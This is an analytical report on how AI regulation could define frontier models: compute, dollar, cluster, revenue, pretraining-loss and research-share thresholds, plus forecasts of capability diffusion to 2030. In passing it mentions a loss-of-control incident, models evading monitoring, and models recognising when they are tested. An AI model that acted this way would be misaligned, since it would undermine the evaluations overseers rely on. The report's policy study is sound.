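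According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that the incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and that the same threshold could exclude other capable models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

The threshold may be only part of the reason. Under SB 53, loss of control over a frontier model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers, but a hack that injured nobody could fall outside the law regardless of how much compute the models had used. If so, lowering the threshold without widening the definition of an incident would not have helped.

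### 10^25 or 10^26?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower number on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks says 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. Rules meant for those models would also apply to smaller companies and independent developers, which are less able to absorb the cost. He thinks this would help established companies against their rivals.

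His figure of 10^27 for the frontier is reasonable for the largest runs, and even a little cautious, since growth of 4.4-fold a year from GPT-4 would put the largest run at about 5 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. But that is a projection, whereas Anthropic's disclosure is direct evidence that a developer can advance the frontier with less than 10^26. Those models used less than ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25. Anthropic's biggest models may be further above it. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov considered 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0, which would be 30 times the threshold, and guessed that the company's next large run might take 1.5 × 10^27.

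The disclosure supports Anthropic's claim that a 10^26 threshold misses capable models. Anthropic's total and SB 53's both count reinforcement learning compute, so the two numbers are comparable. A company that has trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a report at release, don't extend to the company's smaller models.

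A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is also much more capable than it used to be. If algorithms have improved three- to sixfold a year since GPT-4 came out, a developer using the best methods at the end of 2026 could get 30 to 400 times GPT-4's effective compute from a training run of that size. Most small companies don't have the best methods, so their models would be weaker. But Sacks describes models at this level as less capable, and that is true only in comparison with the newest ones.

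Algorithmic progress also limits what Anthropic's proposal can achieve. Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets 25 months of progress if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, or 15 months if it grows sixfold. Some capable models fall below even the proposed threshold. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained in 2024 with only a third of that compute.

Sacks's concern about small companies depends mainly on whether they would be exempt. Renting the computing for a single run costs $19 million, which is too much for a hobbyist but within what many start-ups can raise, and by 2030 the cost may be about $4 million. A compute threshold of 10^25 with no other condition would then cover many small businesses. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers. Under SB 53's present revenue test, a company earning less than $500 million would be exempt from most of the duties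 at either threshold.

McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That is plausible, since a less efficient rival's best models would already exceed 10^26. It counts against the suspicion that Anthropic simply wants to burden its competitors, although a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can afford compliance more easily than almost anyone else.

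The disclosure is more of a problem for proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN considered it very bad news for such agreements, because clusters too small to attract attention may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A cluster of 3,200 H100s could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. He guessed that new methods had made training about three times as efficient, so that matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. Monitoring could then work for longer, but only until methods improve again.

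California must soon decide whether to keep its training-compute threshold. The Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on how to define a frontier model. It stopped accepting public comments at the end of May 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure. In November a state report recommended safety standards for all AI companies and an emergency power to order shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

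## Would another kind of threshold hold up better?

Every alternative to a fixed FLOP threshold corrects one of its faults and adds another. Which fault matters depends on what is changing. Computing may get cheaper while the largest runs stop growing, the largest runs may grow while prices stay flat or rise, or algorithms may improve while prices and the size of the largest runs stay the same. In each case, a threshold can fail by missing models as capable as those it first covered, or by applying rules written for the largest developers to small businesses.

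Heim and Koessler, who defend training compute only as a first filter, accept that tests of a model's abilities track risk better. They also see no obvious direction to move a compute threshold over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because a fixed threshold would come to cover developers with less money.

### A threshold in dollars

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill based that cost on average cloud prices at the start of training. The table shows how much computing $100 million buys on H100s at 40% utilisation.

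| Start of training | Rent per hour | FLOP for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | 6.1 × 10^25 |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| October 2030, if operations per dollar grow 33% a year | | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| October 2030, if they grow 49% a year | | 2.6 × 10^26 |

If the threshold had been only a training cost of $100 million, the amount of compute needed to reach it would have fallen by 28% in the five months to March 2026, as contract rents rose. A company could have come under the law just by training the same model later.

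SB 1047 required a training run to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, so whichever threshold was higher would have applied. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million at every 2026 rental price, so the dollar condition would have made no difference that year. If prices fall from their October 2026 level, it would start to matter between mid-2028 and early 2029. After that, the threshold in FLOP would rise as fast as price-performance.

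This protects small companies, but it works badly if the largest runs stop growing. Suppose they stay at 10^27 FLOP while price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year. The cost of such a run would fall from about $1.9 billion to under $100 million in nine years, and the law would then cover no new models. If algorithms improve instead, capable models become cheaper to train. DeepSeek-V3's final run cost $5.6 million in rent.

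Companies could also argue about which price to use. In October 2026, a run of 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP cost $86 million at the rate paid in completed rentals and $111 million at the median advertised rate.

### A threshold relative to the largest run

A law could instead cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known run. This threshold would rise as budgets grow, but it would also exempt models of a size that had recently worried legislators. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.4-fold a year, the threshold will pass today's record in 19 months. From about October 2024, this rule would have placed no duties on a developer training a new model with as much compute as GPT-4, whatever the model could do.

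That suits a law meant to follow the frontier, but not one aimed at a fixed level of danger. Letting a regulator raise the threshold each year has the same drawback, although the regulator could wait to raise it until tests showed that models of the old size were harmless.

A relative threshold behaves like a fixed one when the largest runs stop growing. When algorithms improve, it misses developers who need less compute to train capable models. If the largest runs use 10^27 FLOP, as David Sacks says, a threshold set at a tenth of that would be 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it.

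Setting the threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest training run. Public estimates were too high for Anthropic's models, and a threshold based on such estimates would also be too high. Even with accurate reports, one company could raise the threshold for all its rivals by training a single enormous model.

### A cap on clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, drafted an international agreement in November 2025 that limits both training runs and hardware. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors can monitor.

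At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to perform 10^24. An unregistered cluster could therefore run small experiments but could not reach the banned level in any practical time.

The cap is in units of performance, so better chips do not loosen it, but they do make it harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $480,000 in 2023, already below the price at which manufacturers lost track of computers in the 1990s. If price-performance grows 33% to 49% a year from its 2025 level, the same performance will cost $57,000 to $100,000 in 2030 and $8,000 to $24,000 in 2035. If chip speed keeps growing 1.41-fold a year, a single chip will exceed the cap about eight years after the H100's release, or around 2030.

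Power use would not reveal a small cluster, because 16 chips at Colossus's average of 1.5 kilowatts per chip use about as much electricity as 20 US households. Inspectors would therefore have to track chips from the factory onwards. This is more practical than tracking personal computers was in the 1980s, because very few companies make advanced AI chips. But inspectors would have to keep tracking the chips as production grew.

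If the largest runs grow while prices stay high, a cluster cap is much easier to enforce, since only rich organisations can exceed it by much. But better algorithms weaken the cap. In 90 days, 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, around a 400th of GPT-4's training compute. If algorithms improve sixfold a year from GPT-4's release, that much compute was enough to match GPT-4 by August 2026, and at threefold a year it will be enough by late 2028. These dates are probably too early, because some methods help small runs less than large ones. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, which shows how much a hardware cap depends on algorithms not improving.

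### A threshold based on the company

SB 53 partly follows this approach by combining a revenue test with its compute threshold. A law with only the revenue test would cover every model a large developer makes, however little compute it took. Of the triggers discussed so far, a revenue test alone holds up best as algorithms improve, at least for companies that are already large.

Revenue barely depends on hardware prices, so cheaper computing lets small companies train more powerful models without bringing them under the law or giving them any duties. A start-up with $1 billion from investors and no revenue could pay for five training runs of 10^26 FLOP at October 2026 rental prices. A revenue test also covers companies that hardly need regulating, such as a large retailer that trains a small model to forecast sales.

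A threshold on AI research spending would avoid both problems. It would also have worked better for DeepSeek than one on the cost of a single run, which was a small fraction of what the company had spent on GPUs. But like any dollar threshold, it allows more computing each year as prices fall.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring what a model has learned instead of what went into it. He argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so developers should track how well it predicts.

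The measure is pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text, the tester averages the negative logarithms:

**loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N**

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

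OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The sources are The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
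| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |
| First models to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | |

A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model through its written reasoning.

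Unlike a FLOP threshold, a loss limit accounts for better pretraining methods. If a developer finds a way to reach a loss of 0.70 with a third as much compute, a limit set at that loss still applies. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred a loss limit to a compute limit because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A loss limit also stays the same when prices change or budgets grow.

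### The acceleration of 2026

How soon a loss limit would take effect depends on which trend in OpenAI's record continues. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's analysis for METR fits two straight lines to that record, one before February 2026 and one after. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the later rate of 0.156 a year, but nearly three years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year.

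The steep part may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) criticises METR's analysis for omitting what gw considers the default explanation, that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described its model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply those methods in larger runs, using the computing power it had since built up.

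This explanation fits the long flat stretch before 2026. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. If gw is right, loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI has acknowledged that its test set is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into tokens. Raschka asked for the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs.

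### Objections to loss limits

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied by publishing his company's loss curve and making three objections, described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

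Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models (interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, and the 52% figure could be higher under a limit because developers would put more effort into training after pretraining.

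Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to tell whether a company that changes its tokens or its training objective is cheating or doing ordinary research.

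His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models on tasks in thousands of environments, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing loss across companies is a smaller problem. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 190. That is 0.76 per token over 250 tokens and 0.54 over 350, although both models predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily provide a shared test set.

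They conclude that a loss limit would be worth having, though less so than other ways of slowing AI. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, progress could catch up very quickly.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan wants to keep publishing loss but add three measurements: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. He links these measurements to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research.

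These measurements would detect gains from reinforcement learning, so they account for algorithmic progress much better than loss does. But nobody can take them until the model exists, and the results can be misleading. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make both the capability score and the tests of evasion less reliable.

Outsiders would also have to trust the evaluators. In its study of Anthropic, METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, but not to publish that evidence. Anthropic said the information it removed "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies may therefore be most reluctant to publish the measurements that are most useful for setting a limit.

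### A cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing used to make AI more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, convert usage on different chips into a common unit, and classify each job by purpose. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them. In the paper's example, a company uses 66% of its computing to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers.

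Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay explosively fast AI development by one year. They expect this to be too little and would use the year to negotiate something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

The cap limits research to a share of the company's computing, so the amount it allows grows as the total grows. Lowering that share from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total computing grows threefold a year, research compute returns to its old level in 16 months. If the budget stays flat and the total grows only through price-performance, at 1.4-fold a year, the return takes more than four years.

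A research cap has an advantage over every other trigger here when algorithms improve, because it slows the search for better methods. By Greenblatt's formula, a 4.4-fold cut in research compute would roughly halve the pace of software progress if research labour stayed the same. The effect could be larger, since AI systems that do research also need compute that counts towards the cap.

The difficulty is classification. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit that this is hard to define precisely. They say their basic method is not secure enough to verify a slowdown if companies are determined to evade it, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more research compute than the cap allows.

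### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | Computing gets cheaper, largest runs stall | Largest runs grow, prices flat or rising | Algorithms improve, hardware stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed FLOP | Fails: reaches small companies | Covers the leaders, and more models each year | Fails: misses efficient models |
| Dollars per run | Fails: eventually covers nothing | Works, but reaches smaller runs when rents rise | Fails: misses cheap, capable models |
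| Share of the largest run | Fails: reaches small companies | Fails: releases models of older sizes | Fails: misses efficient models |
| Cluster size | Fails: too many clusters to track | Works | Fails unless research is restricted too |
| Company revenue | Fails: misses small companies with powerful models | Works, except for companies without revenue | Works for large companies, misses new ones |
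| Pretraining loss | Works, if small developers report it | Works for pretraining | Fails for gains after pretraining |
| Share of compute for research | Weakens over several years | Fails: weakens in about a year | Slows progress without stopping it |

The triggers also differ in what they demand of companies and how easily companies can get around them.

| Trigger | Burden | What companies must reveal | Easiest evasion |
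|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed FLOP | Light | Operations used in training | Leave out compute used by teacher models |
| Dollars per run | Light | Operations and prices | Choose a low market price |
| Share of the largest run | Light for most, but every large developer must report | The size of its largest run | Train below the line with better methods |
| Cluster size | Very heavy: registration and inspection | Where its chips are | Spread chips over many small sites |
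| Company revenue | Light: accountants already count it | Little that is new | Move research into a separate company |
| Pretraining loss | Light to measure, heavy once the limit stops a run | Its progress in pretraining, and its methods if auditors check for cheating | Worsen the score on purpose |
| Share of compute for research | Heavy: a record of every job | How it divides its computing | Mislabel research, or use outside computers |

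## How should forecasts use the two metrics now?

Peak capability is better for predicting when an AI capability will first appear, and price-performance for predicting when smaller developers will be able to train models that have it. How much people can then use it depends on the number of chips in service. Better algorithms affect all three predictions, so forecasts based only on hardware trends usually give dates that are too late.

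| Question | Main hardware figure | What else a forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| When will a capability first appear? | Largest training run, and the leading developers' total computing | Algorithmic progress |
| When can a smaller developer train it? | Operations per dollar | The developer's budget, and which methods it can copy |
| How much of it can people run? | Chips in service | Operations per answer, and competing uses for the chips |

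The last question needs a separate calculation. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, each needing about two operations, and an H100 runs it at 20% of the chip's theoretical speed. One chip then produces about 1,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Using all of them, OpenAI could run about 34 million copies of this model at 50 tokens a second each.

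### The access effect and the performance effect

A single improvement can spread a capability to more developers and also move the leader further ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this by treating a model's performance as the result of two conversions:

**performance = f_a(f_h(dollars))**

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and depends on hardware prices, while f_a converts operations into performance and depends on algorithms. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). The same budget also buys higher performance (the performance effect).

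Suppose a large AI company, a smaller company and an individual each keep their budgets constant, and at first none of them can train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large company gains the capability first, then the smaller company, then the individual. By then the large company's models are far better, so neither of the others has caught up with it.

Smaller developers catch up if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now gains almost nothing on that task. But in direct competition, such as automated trading, even a slight lead can be very profitable.

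Pilz, Heim and Brown then relax their simplifying assumptions. In practice, the leaders' budgets grow faster than other developers'. Leaders also keep some of their methods secret, and several design their own chips. These advantages widen the gap. But a developer can use a model without training it, by paying for access, downloading a released model, or stealing one. Once a company releases a model's parameters, the cost of training no longer limits who has the capability, and price-performance matters only for the cost of running the model.

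Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large budget. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly 1/3,000 of GPT-3's total. A forecast based on the largest training runs could miss a specialised biology model of that size.

### How long a capability takes to spread

If costs fall at a steady rate, the time until a developer can afford a training run is:

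**years = ln(cost ratio) / ln(yearly fall in cost, as a factor)**

The cost ratio is today's cost of the run divided by the developer's budget. Suppose the ratio is 100. If price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year and nothing else changes, the developer must wait ln 100 / ln 1.49, or 11.5 years. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed sixfold a year, the cost falls 8.9-fold a year and the wait is 2.1 years.

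| Cost of the run compared with the budget | Hardware alone | Hardware, and algorithms 3-fold a year | Hardware, and algorithms 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.8 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 times | 11.5 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 17.3 years | 4.6 years | 3.2 years |

Past costs fit the middle column best. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell at least 3.8-fold a year. Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) estimates that the cost of training a model with a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold gap closes in 3.3 years.

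The formula also applies to developers who cannot buy better chips. Scharre calculated that by 2027 a developer limited to older chips by export controls might pay ten times as much for the same training. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight to nine months, or grows about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, better algorithms alone would offset the tenfold cost increase in about 2.4 years, which agrees with his estimate that such developers would be two to three years behind the frontier.

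If the cost of the largest training run rises 2.4-fold a year, a developer with a fixed budget must wait longer to match each year's record model than it did for the previous year's. With hardware progress alone, the wait would grow by 2.2 years with each new year's record. With sixfold algorithmic progress a year as well, it would grow by only about five months.

Multiplying the hardware and algorithm factors probably makes the spread look too fast. An analyst could count some advances under both factors. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, for example, requires both chips with fast 8-bit units and methods that tolerate the lower precision. The sixfold rate also comes from comparing released models, many of them trained by rich companies. A small developer may not know the methods behind those models, and Davidson notes that many methods help little in small runs.

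A shortage of chips also slows the search for better methods, so it is best to treat two years as the short end of the range for a 100-fold gap, unless the leader releases its model.

### Three scenarios to 2030

For rented chips, the identity for training compute becomes simpler, because the rental bill already covers both hardware and time:

**training compute = (operations per dollar) × (dollars spent on the run)**

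The scenarios below start from a largest run of 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses a similar 1.3 × 10^27 for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost $1.9 billion at the October 2026 rent for H100s, assuming 40% utilisation. The last column shows how long a developer with a fixed budget of $19 million would need to match the largest run of 2030, if algorithms improve sixfold a year.

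| Scenario | Operations per dollar, yearly change | Cost of the largest run in 2030 | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Wait for the small developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending doubles every year | × 1.49 | $31 billion | 7.9 × 10^28 | 3.4 years |
| Spending levels off | × 1.49 | $1.9 billion | 4.9 × 10^27 | 2.1 years |
| Spending doubles, rising rents cancel the gains from better chips | No change | $31 billion | 1.6 × 10^28 | 4.1 years |
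| Spending doubles, computing costs 38% more each year | ÷ 1.38 | $31 billion | 4.4 × 10^27 | 5.0 years |

In the last scenario, the leader spends 16 times as much as in 2026 and still has a smaller run than if its budget had stayed flat while computing got cheaper. Four years of such increases are unlikely, because high rents pay for new data centres. The 38% is the rise in the price of one-year H100 contracts over just five months to March 2026. But a year or two of rising rents could easily delay what a spending-based forecast predicts.

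Both developers pay the same rents, so the gap in computing between them is the ratio of their budgets, which grows from 100 to 1,600 if the leader's spending doubles each year. Prices don't affect this gap, but they determine how long the smaller developer has to wait.

Even the first scenario is slower than the recent trend of 4.4-fold growth a year, which would bring the largest run to 3.7 × 10^29 FLOP. The scenario leaves out longer runs, which contributed to past growth but are near their practical limit. Scharre projected runs of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's, by the late 2020s or early 2030s. The first scenario is close to that projection, passing that size in late 2029, while *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* projects a model of that size in 2028.

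Over the first year or two, the starting point is less certain than any of the growth rates. Kaplan's disclosure implies that some frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP. The table starts at 10^27, so all its compute and cost figures are ten times too high for a developer starting at 10^26.

Translating compute into capabilities requires another assumption. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied METR's "time horizon", the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. They derived that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew 1.49-fold a year instead of 4.4-fold, the horizon would take nearly four times as long to double.

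That result depends on how Whitfill and colleagues link algorithms to investment in compute. Their model rules out AI continuing to speed up its own improvement on a fixed stock of hardware. If AI already does much of the work of finding better methods, as METR estimated for Anthropic in 2026, progress would slow less than they predict when investment levels off.

### What could stop spending from growing?

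Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned that growth in training compute was about to slow. In *AI and Compute*, named after OpenAI's 2018 article, they asked what it would cost to keep doubling compute every 3.4 months.

| Comparison | Cost | When the largest run would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
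| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Everything the US economy produces in a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

Even if the computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only slightly, to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have done so.

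Lohn and Musser were right about individual training runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 costs a little over half as much as the National Ignition Facility. But Epoch AI puts the whole industry's capital spending on AI in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, more than twice the Apollo figure. Most of this money pays for serving customers, for experiments and for computing unrelated to the leading models. They also warned that the price of computing might rise if demand outran supply, as happened with rental prices in 2026.

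Electricity could limit the largest machines before money does. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues extended the trends in their study of AI supercomputers to June 2030. The leading machine would then have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They thought companies could probably find the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site uses that much power. Developers might respond by splitting a training run among several sites. The largest training run would then keep growing after the largest single machine had stopped, and a forecaster who tracked only machines would see a slowdown that had not affected AI training.

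Bigger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer must wait for computing at each level of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
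| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year. Investors will probably want to see the returns from one stage before paying for the next, so the delays accumulate. At the growth rate Epoch AI used for OpenAI, a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but with these delays it would take until about 2035. There are exceptions, such as xAI's Colossus, which took only 122 days to build. A developer can also keep increasing the size of its largest run for another year or two by using more of its existing chips for training.

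The leading developers can still grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI found that the five developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. If their computing grows fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. To keep growing fourfold, capital spending would then have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

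Customers may not keep funding growth at this pace for much longer. Phillips reported that by the end of November 2026, use of AI had surged but customers' spending had slowed sharply because prices per token had fallen. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told him that the businesses using AI the most were slowing their spending fastest. This is hard to reconcile with the rapid rise in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue up to August, unless growth weakened in the autumn or customers elsewhere behaved differently.

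A slowdown in total spending would not immediately stop the largest runs from growing. The $31 billion run in the first scenario would take over 60% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. OpenAI could pay for it even if its budget stopped growing, though it would have to use less computing for experiments and for serving customers. A slowdown in total spending is therefore an early warning of a slowdown in training runs, which may take several years to follow.

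### Could unused hardware allow a sudden jump?

A hardware overhang exists when much more computing power is available than AI developers are using. If someone discovers a better method during an overhang, they can immediately train a much larger model or run many copies of it. Capabilities would then jump suddenly, even though hardware had improved gradually.

AI had a large overhang in 2012, when the fastest supercomputer could have done AlexNet's training arithmetic in under two minutes. Once researchers saw what neural networks could do, they increased the compute in the largest training runs 300,000-fold. But this took more than five years, because they also had to write new software, collect data and persuade someone to pay for bigger experiments. The overhang caused unusually fast growth, a weaker effect than the overnight jump that the argument implies.

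The usual reply is that no such overhang exists today because leading developers already use all the computing they can buy. Rising rents in 2026 and the small number of idle chips support this. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. Most of the rest were probably waiting for installation.

However, chips already in use can be reassigned. Much of the world's AI computing goes to recommending videos and advertisements or serving less advanced models. Even if OpenAI somehow took over all of it, its computing would grow only seven- to tenfold, equivalent to less than two years of its recent growth.

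A leading developer can also move its own chips from other work to a single training run. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 17 days, or one of 10^28 FLOP in less than six months. OpenAI would have to stop serving customers and running experiments, and link chips across many sites. It has little reason to do this for an ordinary model, but it might if a new method promised an enormous advance. The reply to the overhang argument is therefore mostly right about idle chips, but it does not rule out a sudden tenfold increase in the largest run.

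By late 2026, some AI start-ups were also quietly trying to rent out capacity they had committed to, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. This weakens the claim that every developer uses all it can buy, but start-ups' spare servers are a small part of total capacity.

A long pause in training could create a new overhang. If the world's stock of AI computing kept tripling every year, it would be nine times as large after a two-year pause. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training. Its size would depend largely on how many chips they still needed to serve existing models.

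### Signs of a new decoupling

Forecasters can watch several figures that change before the dates of new capabilities do.

| Sign | Situation in late 2026 | Change to watch for | Adjustment to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for the same chip | Higher than in spring, with reports of a surplus | A fall lasting several months | Smaller developers can afford a given run sooner |
| Operations per dollar of new chips | 91% better for chips bought in 2025 than in 2024 | Little gain over a whole chip generation | Lower the 1.49-fold rate and lengthen the time for spreading |
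| Largest cluster | Speed grew 2.5-fold a year to 2025 | No growth for more than a year | Delay new capabilities, unless developers train across sites |
| Capital spending | Near $1 trillion, growing about 70% a year | Growth well below 70% | Move towards the scenario in which spending levels off |
| Leading developers' share of computing | Under half for the top five in 2025 | A share near 80% | Limit their growth to that of the total supply |
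| Pretraining loss | Falling about seven times as fast at OpenAI as before 2026 | Rapid falls while hardware stalls | Raise the rate for algorithms and leave the hardware trend alone |

Forecasts of operations per dollar should change the most slowly. Chips bought in 2024 were only 23% better value than those bought in 2023, according to Epoch AI, so a forecaster should wait for a full chip generation before changing the long-run rate. Rents change much faster, but they mostly affect what a run costs over the next year.

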